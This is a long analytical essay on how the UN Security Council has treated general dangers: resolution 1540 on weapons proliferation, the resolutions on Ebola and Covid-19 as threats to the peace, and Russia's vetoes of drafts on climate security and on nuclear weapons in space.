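Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland asked for a public debate before the vote. More than a quarter of the UN's members signed up to speak, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004). The Philippine delegate, who opened the debate, said that "those who are bound should be heard".

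Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, made the most detailed case against the draft. Its ambassador, Munir Akram, questioned whether the Council had the right to prescribe legislation. He argued that the danger of non-state actors obtaining these weapons "may be real, but it is not imminent", and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. He also objected that five states with both nuclear weapons and vetoes were not the right overseers of non-proliferation, and he feared that a Chapter VII text could later be used to justify sanctions or force. Pakistan had particular reasons to worry, since it had nuclear weapons, had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and had just been embarrassed by the Khan affair.

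India, which was not on the Council, shared several of these concerns. Its ambassador, V. K. Nambiar, asked, "Who will monitor the monitors?" On the eve of the vote, he wrote in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* (Nambiar, 2004) that India generally supported the draft but would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, or outside standards that conflicted with its constitution or infringed its sovereignty.

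Brazil and Algeria thought the sponsors could leave out the reference to Chapter VII, since Article 25 already obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. If it had to stay, they wanted it to cover only the first three paragraphs. The sponsors kept it for the whole text. Britain's delegate said the reference emphasized that the requirements were serious and binding, and assured the meeting that any enforcement action would need a new Council decision.

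The sponsors gave ground on other points:

| Earlier drafts | Who objected | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| States to "interdict" suspect shipments if necessary | China | States to "take cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking" |
| All states to adopt and implement arms control treaties | Pakistan | States to promote and strengthen treaties "to which they are parties" |
| No clear limit to future conduct | Pakistan | Clarified as applying only to the future |
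| No mention of disarmament | Germany and many others | Disarmament mentioned in the preamble |
| No committee, then one for up to six months | Canada, Chile, Germany and others wanted longer | A committee for up to two years |
| Chapter VII applies to every numbered paragraph | Brazil, Algeria, Benin | Unchanged |

Pakistan voted for the revised resolution. Akram told the Council that three revisions had made this possible, but he also repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", according to the UN Security Council record of 28 April. He added that Pakistan would refuse any demand for access to its nuclear facilities.

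### Why all five permanent members voted yes

A common explanation is that resolution 1540 restrained private actors but not the permanent members' own arsenals. The wording is consistent with this. A weapons laboratory working for its government acts under "the lawful authority" of a state, so paragraphs 1 and 2 do not prohibit its work. In the preamble the Council condemned proliferation, which does not obviously include keeping weapons a state already has. In paragraph 5 it also ruled out any reading that would alter rights under the NPT, which recognises only the five permanent members as nuclear-weapon states.

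The dispute over disarmament is the closest thing to a test of this explanation. Germany and others wanted disarmament in the numbered paragraphs, where it might have imposed obligations on the nuclear powers, but the sponsors confined it to the preamble. Britain's delegate said that adding too many issues would "risk deadlock". Spain's delegate said the resolution would in no way make states with such weapons meet their disarmament obligations sooner. Datan suspects that the Americans and British left disarmament out of the early drafts so that they could concede a mention of it later.

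However, this explanation does not account for all of the history. None of the drafts Datan describes threatened the permanent members' arsenals, yet the five took months to agree. China held out longest, objecting to the word "interdict". It distrusted the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led coalition for intercepting weapons shipments, and did not want the Council to endorse the coalition's methods. China agreed only after the word was removed.

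The resolution also placed duties on the permanent members, whose companies, ports and laboratories all come under paragraphs 2 and 3. These duties required fewer changes from them than from many other states because, as Britain's delegate observed, a government with strong controls might not have to add anything. The five also shared a fear of terrorism. Russia recalled terrorist attacks in Moscow, and Britain cited Osama bin Laden's remark that obtaining nuclear weapons was a "duty".

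The five permanent members would therefore probably not have voted for the resolution if it had affected their own arsenals, but sparing the arsenals was not enough to secure their votes. They also had to agree that the danger was serious, and each had to be confident that it could veto any later attempt to punish a breach. The point about the arsenals is an inference from what the sponsors chose to leave out, since nobody put a draft that affected them to a vote. It matters for any AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, because governments may have AI programmes of their own to protect.

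### A committee that cannot punish

The Council set up the 1540 Committee, made up of its own fifteen members, to collect national reports, draw on outside expertise and report back. The United States at first resisted having any follow-up body and agreed to one only about two weeks before the vote. The committee cannot impose penalties, and because it works by consensus, one member can hold up its decisions. A government that ignores the resolution breaches the Charter, but there are no consequences unless the Council itself acts.

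The committee has lasted far beyond its original two years. After the Covid-19 pandemic delayed a review of its work, the Council briefly extended its mandate in April 2021 and again in February 2022 (Security Council Report, *November 2022 Monthly Forecast*, 2022). On 30 November 2022 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2663, which extends the mandate to 30 November 2032 and requires a full review after five years and another before the next renewal.

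That vote followed a dispute about the committee's experts, who could carry out their proposals only if no committee member objected. The United States complained that none of the Council's other subsidiary bodies worked under "such self-defeating constraints". Russia warned against letting the committee become "an invigilator, controller or judge". Mexico, which chaired the committee, had drafted an annex setting out the experts' role, but according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022), it dropped the annex after Russia objected. The Council instead told the committee to review its internal guidelines.

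By the spring of 2005 the committee had received 112 national reports. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025), which its chair delivered on 19 November 2025, gives these figures:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| UN member states that have submitted a report | 185 |
| Member states that have never submitted one | 8 |
| States with a national point of contact | 156 |
| States that have submitted a voluntary action plan | 39 |
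| States offering assistance to others | 46 |
| New requests for assistance in 2025 | 5 |

These numbers measure participation better than safety. A government counts toward the total of 185 if it describes steps it has taken or only plans to take. The chair did not say how many states had passed the laws that paragraph 2 requires, and called full implementation "a long-term task". Still, almost every government, including many whose delegates had doubts in 2004, has accepted that it should account to the committee.

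### The charge of world legislation

Some Council members described the Council's actions as legislation. In the April 2004 debate, Angola's delegate said that with resolution 1373 the Council had brought into force "legislation binding all States", and Spain's delegate said the Council was now "legislating for the entire international community". The international lawyer Paul Szasz had already titled a 2002 article *The Security Council Starts Legislating*.

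*Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter* (de la Serna Galván, 2011) uses Edward Yemin's definition to judge whether that word fits. Under this definition, a legislative act is unilateral, creates or changes a legal norm, and applies repeatedly to people or states in general. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 meet every part of the definition. The sanctions on Rhodesia, the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda do not, because the Council was responding each time to a particular situation.

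Critics say the Charter gives the Council no such role. States usually take on new obligations by consenting to a treaty, but here fifteen governments decided for 191. Iran's delegate, Danesh-Yazdi, said the Charter had not authorised the Council to act as "a global legislature" (*Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*). India warned that legislating under Chapter VII could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Björn Elberling, one of the lawyers de la Serna Galván cites, argues that Article 41 does not extend to general rules because all the measures it lists, such as cutting trade or diplomatic ties, deal with concrete situations.

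The textual argument is weaker than it looks, because the list in Article 41 is open-ended and Article 39 refers to "any" threat to the peace. Article 39's drafters chose not to define the phrase, and its text does not require a threat to be imminent, although Akram assumed that it did. The objection about consent is harder to answer.

Supporters of resolution 1540 argued mainly that the matter was urgent. Britain's delegate said that "only the Security Council can act with the necessary speed and authority". Singapore's delegate agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiations could take years. General Assembly talks on a nuclear terrorism convention supported this point, having been stalled since before 2001. The Assembly adopted that convention in April 2005, after seven years of negotiation. Agreeing a treaty was therefore slow but possible, although this one covered only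 the nuclear part of the problem.

Urgency justifies quick action better than it justifies permanent duties. Algeria accepted that the Council had to act, but called this exceptional and wanted governments to negotiate a treaty at the same time. New Zealand called the draft "a critical stopgap measure rather than an optimal solution". Yet the Council put no time limit on the duties, and they remain in force more than twenty years later.

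France offered another defence, that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state free to choose its own penalties and regulations. That freedom makes the intrusion smaller, but a parliament told to pass a law on a subject still can't choose whether to pass one. For that reason, Brazil had asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national congresses.

The unanimous votes also helped. Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan voted for resolution 1540 despite their objections, so the sponsors could present it as more than a project of the great powers. But a vote by fifteen governments is not a substitute for the consent of the others. India pointed out that resolution 1373 had also passed unanimously but still ran into limits in practice. The later reports to the committee are better evidence of acceptance, although writing a report takes a government much less effort than enforcing export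 controls.

The veto makes such orders hard to undo. To repeal the duties in resolution 1540, the Council would have to adopt a new decision, which any permanent member could block. The committee's mandate, however, ends in 2032 unless the Council renews it, so a single veto of the renewal could end the monitoring while every state remained bound by the duties.

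## Ebola and Covid-19: disease as a threat to the peace

The Council could order governments to make terrorism and weapons proliferation crimes because they are human acts. On 18 September 2014 it found that an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which nobody had caused deliberately, was also a threat to the peace. Ebola is a viral disease that spreads through contact with body fluids and kills about half of the people who catch it. The Council stated this finding as firmly as its earlier ones on Rhodesia and terrorism, but this time it gave no orders.

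### The epidemic and the request for help

By the day of the vote, the World Health Organization had reports of more than 5,500 infections and well over 2,500 deaths, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, told the Council that these figures were vast underestimates, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). Cases were doubling about every three weeks. David Nabarro, who coordinated the UN's work on Ebola, said that cases were growing exponentially while the response was "linear", and estimated that the response had to become twenty times larger. Jackson Niamah, a health worker with the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, said by video from Monrovia, the Liberian capital, that his treatment centre was turning people away for lack of beds and that they were dying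 at the door.

The presidents of the three countries had written to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, on 29 August to ask for a coordinated international response that would also support their economies, which were suffering from restrictions on trade and transport. Other states had closed borders and airlines had cancelled flights. Australia's delegate said these restrictions also made it harder to fly in medical staff. Like Britain's request over Rhodesia, the presidents' letter made it hard to object that the UN was interfering in domestic affairs.

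The United States proposed Resolution 2177, and the Council adopted it unanimously. UN members can co-sponsor a draft even if they have no seat on the Council. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries had co-sponsored this one, more than for any earlier resolution. Scrip's *Ebola*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade press, gives the number as 134.

### A finding without an order

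The Council found that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to the peace. This finding was about the scale of one epidemic, not the virus itself or epidemics in general, so resolution 2177 does not cover later outbreaks in the way that resolution 1373 covers later acts of terrorism. The Council did not blame any government.

In the preamble, the Council reasoned that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and might lead to civil unrest and a worse political and security climate. It had reason to worry. Liberia and Sierra Leone had emerged from civil wars about a decade earlier, and two days before the vote, villagers in Womey, Guinea, had killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about Ebola. France's delegate said that the epidemic was a threat particularly because some of the countries were just emerging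 from conflict. On that view, a disease threatens the peace through the disorder it may cause, and a high death toll alone would not be enough. Chile's delegate argued more broadly that threats to the peace were not limited to armed conflict.

The thirteen numbered paragraphs are much milder than the finding. The Council "encourages" the three governments to speed up diagnosis and isolation of patients. It "calls on" states to lift general travel and border restrictions, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the region. It "urges" states to follow the recommendations WHO had issued under the International Health Regulations, the main treaty rules on outbreaks that cross borders. The Council "decides" only to "remain seized of the matter", the usual formula for keeping a subject on its agenda. The text doesn't mention Chapter VII, and a government that kept its border closed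 didn't violate any Council order.

Article 39 allows this combination, but the Council could also have ordered states to reopen their borders. Only requesting it probably helped the United States collect so many co-sponsors, since governments could support the text without accepting any new duty.

### UNMEER and the travel restrictions

Ban told the same meeting that he would set up a UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), and the General Assembly endorsed the plan the next day in resolution 69/1. The Assembly had to be involved because it approves the UN's budget, but some governments also preferred it to the Council on principle. Colombia's delegate said that the crisis was "not strictly a security matter" and that the Assembly should decide who was competent to deal with it. Argentina, although a member of the Council, also wanted the Assembly to take responsibility for the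 mission. UNMEER worked from Ghana under an American UN official, Anthony Banbury, and closed in July 2015. The Council, which had declared the outbreak a threat to the peace, did not create or direct the UN's main operation against it.

States complied unevenly with the request on travel. Morocco and Turkey told the Council that their national airlines were still flying to the region, but the airlines had already kept those routes open before the resolution. In late October Australia, which had voted for the resolution and criticised blanket restrictions, stopped processing visa applications from the affected countries. Canada did much the same a few days later. Later that year the Council again "strongly" urged states, airlines and shipping companies to maintain their links with the region, as the United Nations reported.

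It is hard to credit the resolution with much of the eventual success against the disease. Nabarro told the Council later in 2014 that new cases were rising more slowly, but several of the likely causes came before the vote or had little to do with it. WHO had published its response plan on 28 August. The United States had already announced that it would send 3,000 troops, and Britain, China and Cuba had also promised help. In the affected countries, burial teams and families were changing the funeral practices that had spread the virus. Several of the meeting's roughly forty-five speakers announced new aid, but some of their governments might have given it anyway. The epidemic ended in 2016, after about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

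### HIV in 2000 and Congo in 2018

The Council had first discussed a disease as a security problem on 10 January 2000, when the American vice-president, Al Gore, chaired a meeting on AIDS in Africa. That July it adopted *Resolution 1308 (2000)*, which is mostly about peacekeepers, who can catch HIV and spread it. The Council encouraged governments to offer their troops education, counselling and voluntary testing. It warned that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security", but did not determine that it was a threat to the peace.

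In October 2018 the Council took up a new Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups were attacking health teams three or four times a week on average. News24's *UN demands immediate halt to attacks in Ebola areas in DRC* (2018) reports 239 confirmed and 35 probable cases, a small fraction of the West African total in 2014. Ethiopia and Sweden led the negotiations on the resolution, and all fifteen members voted for it, according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2018).

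In *Resolution 2439 (2018)*, the UN Security Council found that existing disorder in Congo was helping Ebola to spread, whereas in 2014 it had feared that the disease would cause disorder in West Africa. The Council recalled its determination in an earlier resolution that the general situation in Congo was a threat to the peace, and it made no separate finding about Ebola. It called for an immediate end to hostilities by all armed groups and demanded safe access for medical workers.

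| Resolution | Disease | Wording on security | Main request or demand | WHO emergency declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1308, 17 July 2000 | HIV/AIDS | "may pose a risk to stability and security" | Prevention and voluntary testing for peacekeepers | The procedure did not yet exist |
| 2177, 18 September 2014 | Ebola, West Africa | Extent of the outbreak "constitutes a threat" | Send aid, lift general travel restrictions | 41 days earlier |
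| 2439, 30 October 2018 | Ebola, Congo | Situation in Congo "continues to constitute a threat" | End attacks, give health workers access | Came later, in July 2019 |
| 2532, 1 July 2020 | Covid-19 | "likely to endanger" peace and security | Ceasefire in conflicts on the Council's agenda | 153 days earlier |

The Council's 2018 demand did not make Congo safe for health workers. In April 2019 gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, an epidemiologist working for WHO, at a hospital in Butembo. The Council routinely demands that armed groups stop fighting, and the resolution did not depend on a new idea of security.

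### The argument over naming the WHO

WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 23 March, Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire so that aid workers could reach people in war zones. France and Tunisia sponsored a draft resolution supporting the appeal. Although no member publicly argued for continued fighting, the Council did not adopt the draft until 1 July.

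The United States and China disagreed about how to describe the response to the pandemic. The Trump administration accused WHO of being under Chinese control and opposed any mention of it, even indirect. China rejected an American proposal to refer to governments' commitments to transparency and accountability in handling the outbreak. The sponsors broke the deadlock by removing the disputed language. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, a commentary in the European Society of International Law's *ESIL Reflections*, calls the result a "watered-down compromise" and notes that the text no longer mentioned WHO or the International Health Regulations.

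One indirect reference to WHO survived in the preamble, which mentions General Assembly resolution 74/270, where the Assembly recognised WHO's crucial role. The Assembly adopted that resolution on 2 April, three months before the Council managed to adopt its own.

*Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (Heusgen, 2020) records fifteen votes in favour of the Covid-19 resolution, cast in writing because of the pandemic. The resolution's preamble repeats the phrase "unprecedented extent" from the Ebola resolution, but where the Council in 2014 was "determining" that the outbreak "constitutes a threat", in 2020 it was "considering" that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security. The later wording is close to that of Article 34 and falls short of a determination.

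The numbered paragraphs are stronger than the preamble. The Council "demands" an immediate end to hostilities in all situations on its agenda and calls for a humanitarian pause of at least ninety days. It exempts military operations against Islamic State, Al-Qaida and other terrorist groups it has listed. A demand for a ceasefire resembles the provisional measures in Article 40, in Chapter VII, so the preamble and the demand seem to belong to different chapters of the Charter, and lawyers can disagree about whether the demand is binding. The Council threatened no penalty for ignoring it, and the war in Yemen, among others, continued.

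The Council used milder wording for Covid-19 than for Ebola, even though the outbreak was far larger. By 1 July 2020 governments had reported more than ten million cases of Covid-19 and about half a million deaths, compared with 5,500 cases of Ebola when the Council made its finding in 2014. The Council may have softened the phrase partly to reach agreement, or it may have seen its task as preventing the pandemic from causing conflict. The known dispute was about WHO and transparency, so it does not show which explanation is right. The political conditions were also very different. In 2014 three small countries wanted help and no permanent member had a reason to refuse. In 2020 the virus had spread from China and was killing large numbers of Americans, and the Chinese and American governments each wanted a text that did not blame them.

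The gap between 41 days and 153 should also be read with care, because both figures count from WHO's emergency declarations. WHO did not declare the Ebola emergency until August 2014, although Guinea had reported the outbreak in March, and many people criticised the delay. Counted from the first reports to WHO, the Council took about six months in both epidemics. The quarrel between the United States and China still accounts for much of the delay after March 2020, when the Council had a specific proposal to consider.

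In February 2021 the Council adopted Resolution 2565, its second on the pandemic, which called for fairer access to vaccines and for ceasefires so that health workers could vaccinate people.

### Is the Council the right body for epidemics?

Supporters of the Council's role in 2014 argued mainly on security and practical grounds. South Korea's delegate said Ebola was "unravelling societies" and endangering the results of years of peacebuilding, and Rwanda's delegate also thought this justified bringing the subject to the Council. Chan went further and called the outbreak a threat to national security well beyond the region. The practical argument was that an epidemic on this scale needed aircraft, field hospitals and engineers, which armies have and health ministries usually lack. Presidents and defence ministers are more likely to release them for a security crisis than for a health programme.

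None of the three countries went back to war. This is weak evidence against the Council's prediction, because the aid that arrived may have prevented the unrest the Council feared. The claim on which the finding rested was therefore never tested.

The opposing argument is that the Council's powers are poorly suited to an epidemic. It can order embargoes and authorise force, but neither treats patients, and it has no budget for clinics. Argentina's delegate blamed the crisis on inequality and poor health systems. According to a United Nations summary, most participants at a later Council meeting on the lessons of the epidemic agreed that the lack of public health services had created the greatest vulnerability. Governments need many years to build those services, far longer than an outbreak stays on the Council's agenda. Calling an outbreak a threat to the peace could also frighten other states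 into closing their borders, which the Council was asking them not to do.

Covid-19 added another objection, that a health question before the Council becomes subject to the permanent members' quarrels. The General Assembly's resolution of April 2020 supports this, because the Assembly acted sooner than the Council and could name the agency in charge. However, an Assembly resolution cannot bind armed groups or governments, and the sponsors of resolution 2532 wanted a ceasefire. The argument for the Council is therefore most convincing where fighting keeps doctors from patients, as in Congo. It is weaker for travel restrictions and funding, because in 2014 the Council only made requests on those subjects, which WHO or the Assembly could also have made.

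### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

Congo declared another Ebola outbreak in May 2026, in the north-eastern province of Ituri, and WHO declared an international emergency the same month. Guterres called it the fastest-spreading Ebola epidemic ever recorded. By 26 August the country had 5,713 confirmed cases and 2,744 deaths (de Andres, 2026, *UN chief warns Ebola outbreak in DR Congo spreading faster*). The case count had already passed the number reported when the Council made its finding in 2014. By 17 November WHO (2026) had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths across eight provinces. The Bundibugyo virus, the species responsible, had no licensed vaccine or treatment when the epidemic began.

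The Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution on this epidemic. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that Ebola was among the expected subjects of the Council's 29 September meeting on Congo, alongside ceasefire monitoring and tension with Rwanda. The UN put its existing humanitarian coordinator in Congo in charge of the response, with a senior Ebola coordinator working alongside him, rather than setting up a new mission like UNMEER. In *'Time Is Not On Our Side,' UN Relief Chief Warns*, Fletcher (2026) told governments on 1 September that Ebola had killed more than forty health workers and that attackers had hit treatment centres and ambulances.

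The United States, which had led the Council's response in 2014, left WHO at the start of 2026 over the agency's handling of Covid-19, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Outbreak in DR Congo Spreading Rapidly, Says WHO Head Tedros*. Its departure may have made it harder to negotiate a resolution praising or instructing WHO, although the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, thanked Washington for contributing money quickly. A simpler possible explanation is that the Council had treated the situation in Congo as a threat to the peace for years, so a new finding about Ebola would have given it no new powers there.

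## Climate change and weapons in space: drafts on future dangers that were vetoed

No permanent member vetoed the Council's resolutions on Ebola or Covid-19. But in December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft on climate change whose sponsors asked less of governments than the Council had over Ebola. In April 2024 it vetoed a draft on nuclear weapons in space that mostly restated obligations Russia already had. Neither draft contained a determination under Article 39 or an order to any state.

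### What Ireland and Niger asked for

The Council had debated climate change since 2007, but its only general text was a modest presidential statement in 2011. Germany prepared a resolution in 2020 but dropped it after the Trump administration said it would block any general text, according to Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council and Climate Change* (2022). Ireland and Niger, both elected members, tried again in 2021 with a less ambitious draft.

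In the preamble to the UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2021), the sponsors wrote that drought, floods and rising seas can lead to hunger and displacement, "posing a key risk to global peace, security, and stability". Most of the seventeen numbered paragraphs concerned the UN's own work. The Council would have asked the Secretary-General to report within two years on how climate change affected security in places already on its agenda, and to make climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict prevention strategies. It would have encouraged UN missions to take on climate specialists, as the mission in Somalia already had. None of these paragraphs mentioned greenhouse gas emissions. The UN press release *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk into Conflict-Prevention* describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, but the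 draft doesn't mention that chapter.

According to Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021), the draft had 113 co-sponsors, the second-highest number in the Council's history after the Ebola resolution. On 13 December, twelve members voted for it, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained.

Some supporters had doubts about forcing a vote. France urged Ireland to avoid a showdown because it worried that a veto would set the subject back. Ireland's ambassador, Geraldine Byrne Nason, said afterwards that the sponsors had not expected a veto when they began, but *Russia's 'nyet' does not mean climate security is off the Security Council*, a commentary from the Norwegian research institute NUPI, calls the result predictable.

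### The objection that climate change belongs elsewhere

Two weeks before the vote, China, India and Russia sent the other members nearly identical letters. They argued that climate change belonged with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose 197 parties negotiate by consensus, and that a few governments on the Council should not impose their position on everyone else. They also denied that "equating climate change with security concerns" had a clear scientific basis, according to Security Council Report's *Climate Change and Security* (2021).

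At the UN Security Council's *8926th meeting* (2021), India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, made the fullest case against the draft. He asked what the Council could do that the UNFCCC could not, and answered that it could take decisions without most developing countries. Under the UNFCCC, rich countries had accepted a larger share of the burden because of their past emissions, and had promised money and technology. Tirumurti said they had fallen well short of those promises and were using the link between climate and security to obscure this. China's ambassador complained that the draft left out the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

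Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, focused on the Council's powers. He opposed "a generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security, because each conflict has its own causes. He argued that governments could use climate change as a pretext to put almost any country on the Council's agenda, because it affects the whole world. His deputy had already warned reporters about bringing Chapter VII into climate policy.

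Byrne Nason replied that the draft dealt with climate risks in conflicts already on the agenda, "no more, no less". The sponsors had acknowledged in the preamble that the UNFCCC and the Paris Agreement were the primary forums for negotiating the global response. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council had adopted resolutions on the coronavirus when the World Health Organization existed, if it could not act on matters that were another body's responsibility.

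The objection doesn't hold against the draft as written, because the UNFCCC doesn't run peacekeeping missions and would have lost nothing to a report on drought and fighting in Somalia. It is stronger as a warning about precedent, since the Council's non-binding 1992 statement on weapons proliferation helped lead to resolution 1540. India and other states without a veto had more reason to worry about this than Russia, which could veto any later sanctions over climate policy.

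Kenya voted for the draft but shared some of India's suspicion. Its ambassador, Martin Kimani, said that some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker climate commitments at the summit in Glasgow the month before, and asked what they hoped to achieve in New York that they could not in Glasgow.

### Why Russia vetoed the climate draft

The draft placed no limits on fuels or emissions, so it gives little reason to think that Russia, a major exporter of oil and gas, vetoed it to protect that industry. Russia might still have feared that the resolution would lead to such limits, but its stated fear was of intervention in other countries' affairs.

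Russia also showed little sign of holding out for a better text. In October it told the other members that it would not engage further on the draft. The sponsors later dropped a proposal for a special representative on climate risks, but this did not win Russia over. China and India did have demands, chiefly for climate finance, but China did not use its veto. Crisis Group reports that other Council members had warned China that a negative vote could damage its image as a leader in climate diplomacy.

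Russia's behaviour is more consistent with its stated objection to a general link between climate change and security. The Council had already mentioned climate change in resolutions on particular regions, such as one on the Lake Chad Basin in 2017. Four days before the vote, Russia circulated a statement on the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, that listed climate change among the causes of instability. Several members dismissed this as a ploy to divert attention from the Irish and Nigerien draft, and the timing supports them. But Security Council Report found that the mandates of peace operations largely kept their references to climate in 2022, although a few members blocked several presidential statements over similar language.

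Russia applies this principle selectively. It promoted resolution 1540, which also dealt with a general danger, so its objection to the climate draft seems to have depended partly on the subject and on who was promoting it. Nebenzia said that Western governments were using climate change to avoid responsibility for their colonial past and for the conflicts they had helped start.

### The draft on nuclear weapons in orbit

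In February 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a space-based nuclear weapon for attacking satellites. President Vladimir Putin called the accusation unfounded. In March the United States and Japan circulated a draft resolution based on the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which about 115 countries have joined, including all five permanent members. Article IV forbids member countries to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way.

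The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Council that a nuclear explosion in space could destroy thousands of satellites belonging to many countries. The UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2024) affirmed the duties in Article IV and also called on states "not to develop" nuclear weapons specifically designed for orbit. Article IV concerns putting weapons in space, so a government could build such a weapon and keep it on the ground without violating that article. The new call covered development, which is what Washington accused Moscow of.

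China and Russia wanted the Council to call for urgent measures against placing any weapons in space, including conventional ones, and for negotiations on a binding treaty. They had proposed such a treaty in 2008 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The United States and Japan offered a paragraph on the need for further measures, including "legally binding instruments", but this did not satisfy China and Russia. Security Council Report's *Vote on Draft Resolution on Weapons of Mass Destruction in Outer Space* (2024) says the United States objected to the treaty on the grounds that many satellites have both civilian and military uses, so negotiators could not agree on what counts as a weapon, and that inspectors could not check objects in orbit.

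On 24 April the Council first voted on a Chinese and Russian amendment containing their demand. It failed, with seven votes for, seven against and Switzerland abstaining. Thirteen members then voted for the unamended draft, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

Nebenzia compared the draft to putting a roof on a house before building the walls, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024). He said the ban on weapons of mass destruction in space had been in force for 57 years, and the sponsors were repeating it to hide their lack of interest in banning other weapons there. He also accused them of using the Council to introduce "new restrictions" that were not in the treaty, and said, "The Security Council is not the place to do that." Thomas-Greenfield asked why a government that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them, and what it could be hiding.

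### Russia's own draft

Less than four weeks later, Russia put its own draft resolution on weapons in space to a vote in the Council. It had circulated a first draft on 30 April and held one round of negotiations, whereas the United States and Japan had spent more than a month on theirs. France's delegate counted fifteen paragraphs taken directly from the text that Russia had vetoed.

One of the borrowed paragraphs, paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2024) of 20 May, repeats word for word the call not to develop nuclear weapons for orbit, although Nebenzia had objected in April to restrictions that went beyond the treaty. Russia added the failed amendment as paragraph 8 and, in another new paragraph, called on states to conclude a new treaty as soon as possible. The members voted on the draft exactly as they had on the amendment.

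| Text | Sponsoring countries | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and security, 13 December 2021 | 113 | Assess climate risks in conflicts | 12 | 2 | 1 | Defeated by veto |
| Weapons of mass destruction in space, 24 April 2024 | 65 | Obey the 1967 treaty, do not develop such weapons for orbit | 13 | 1 | 1 | Defeated by veto |
| Chinese and Russian amendment, 24 April 2024 | 2 | Prevent the placement of any weapons in space | 7 | 7 | 1 | Short of nine votes |
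| Russia's draft, 20 May 2024 | 6 | Both of the requests about space | 7 | 7 | 1 | Short of nine votes |

By the usual convention, the British, French and American votes against Russia's draft were not vetoes.

Both sides had now argued, when it suited them, that the matter belonged in another forum. In the record of the UN Security Council's *9630th meeting* (2024), Japan's ambassador read Nebenzia's April words back to him and said he saw no consistency in Russia's approach. Nebenzia replied that Western delegations had suddenly discovered the importance of specialised disarmament bodies, after criticising Russia for the same position a few weeks earlier. He had a point, but Britain and Japan had already argued in April that the Council should not pre-empt negotiations elsewhere on a wider ban. Their distinction between reaffirming an existing treaty and promoting a new one is more consistent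 than Russia's position.

Moving either issue to another forum would not have removed the obstacle. The UNFCCC and the Conference on Disarmament both work by consensus, so more governments can block a decision there than in the Council.

### A weapons programme or a negotiating position

The United States says Russia vetoed the space resolution to protect a weapon. *Russia Vetoes UN Resolution on Outer Space Treaty* (Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that the vote raised new concern about a Russian programme to develop one. The American delegate, Robert Wood, told the Council in May that Russia was developing a satellite carrying a nuclear device, but he presented no evidence that other delegations could check. The veto itself proves little, because a government with no such programme might also reject a text that its accuser had written to cast suspicion on it.

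Russia's May draft is weak evidence against the American explanation. A government hiding a programme would be unlikely to ask the Council to condemn it if it thought the Council would agree, but Russia had little reason to expect the draft to pass. The draft kept language that had just failed, and Ecuador's ambassador, who voted for it, asked why members should go through "a useless process whose outcome was already known". Even if the Council had adopted the draft, its call not to develop such weapons would not have been binding.

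The public record best supports the view that Russia was defending a bargaining position. It had sought a treaty on all weapons in space since 2008, and accepting a separate text on nuclear weapons would have given the United States what it wanted without progress on that treaty. Putin had complained in February that Washington was trying to drag Russia into talks on terms that benefited only the United States. Russia could have held this position and also had a secret programme. The United States and Japan had their own objections to the amendment, but if they had accepted it, Russia's next vote would have shown how much the wider ban mattered to it.

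The two subjects also created different difficulties for the sponsors. Nobody could blame climate change on one government, so Ireland and Niger accused no one, but they also had no single action to ask the Council to stop. In the space case, the action was obvious, but it was also obvious that Russia was the country accused. A Russian vote in favour might have looked like a response to the American charge, and Russia could veto the draft.

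### Both subjects since the vetoes

Russia had to explain its space veto in the General Assembly on 6 May 2024, in the debate that now follows every veto. That December, the Assembly adopted its own resolution on weapons of mass destruction in space. In 2023 it had set up two rival working groups on space security, one proposed by Britain to develop norms of responsible behaviour and the other proposed by Russia to pursue a binding treaty. Governments later merged them into a single group, which is due to run until 2028.

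The Council does not appear to have voted again on a general resolution on either subject. The prospects for a climate resolution improved slightly when India left the Council at the end of 2022 and several supporters joined, but Russia could still veto one. The American position has changed with each administration. The United States threatened to block a climate text in 2020 and voted for one in 2021, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement for the second time. Russia and the United States might therefore both veto a new climate draft.

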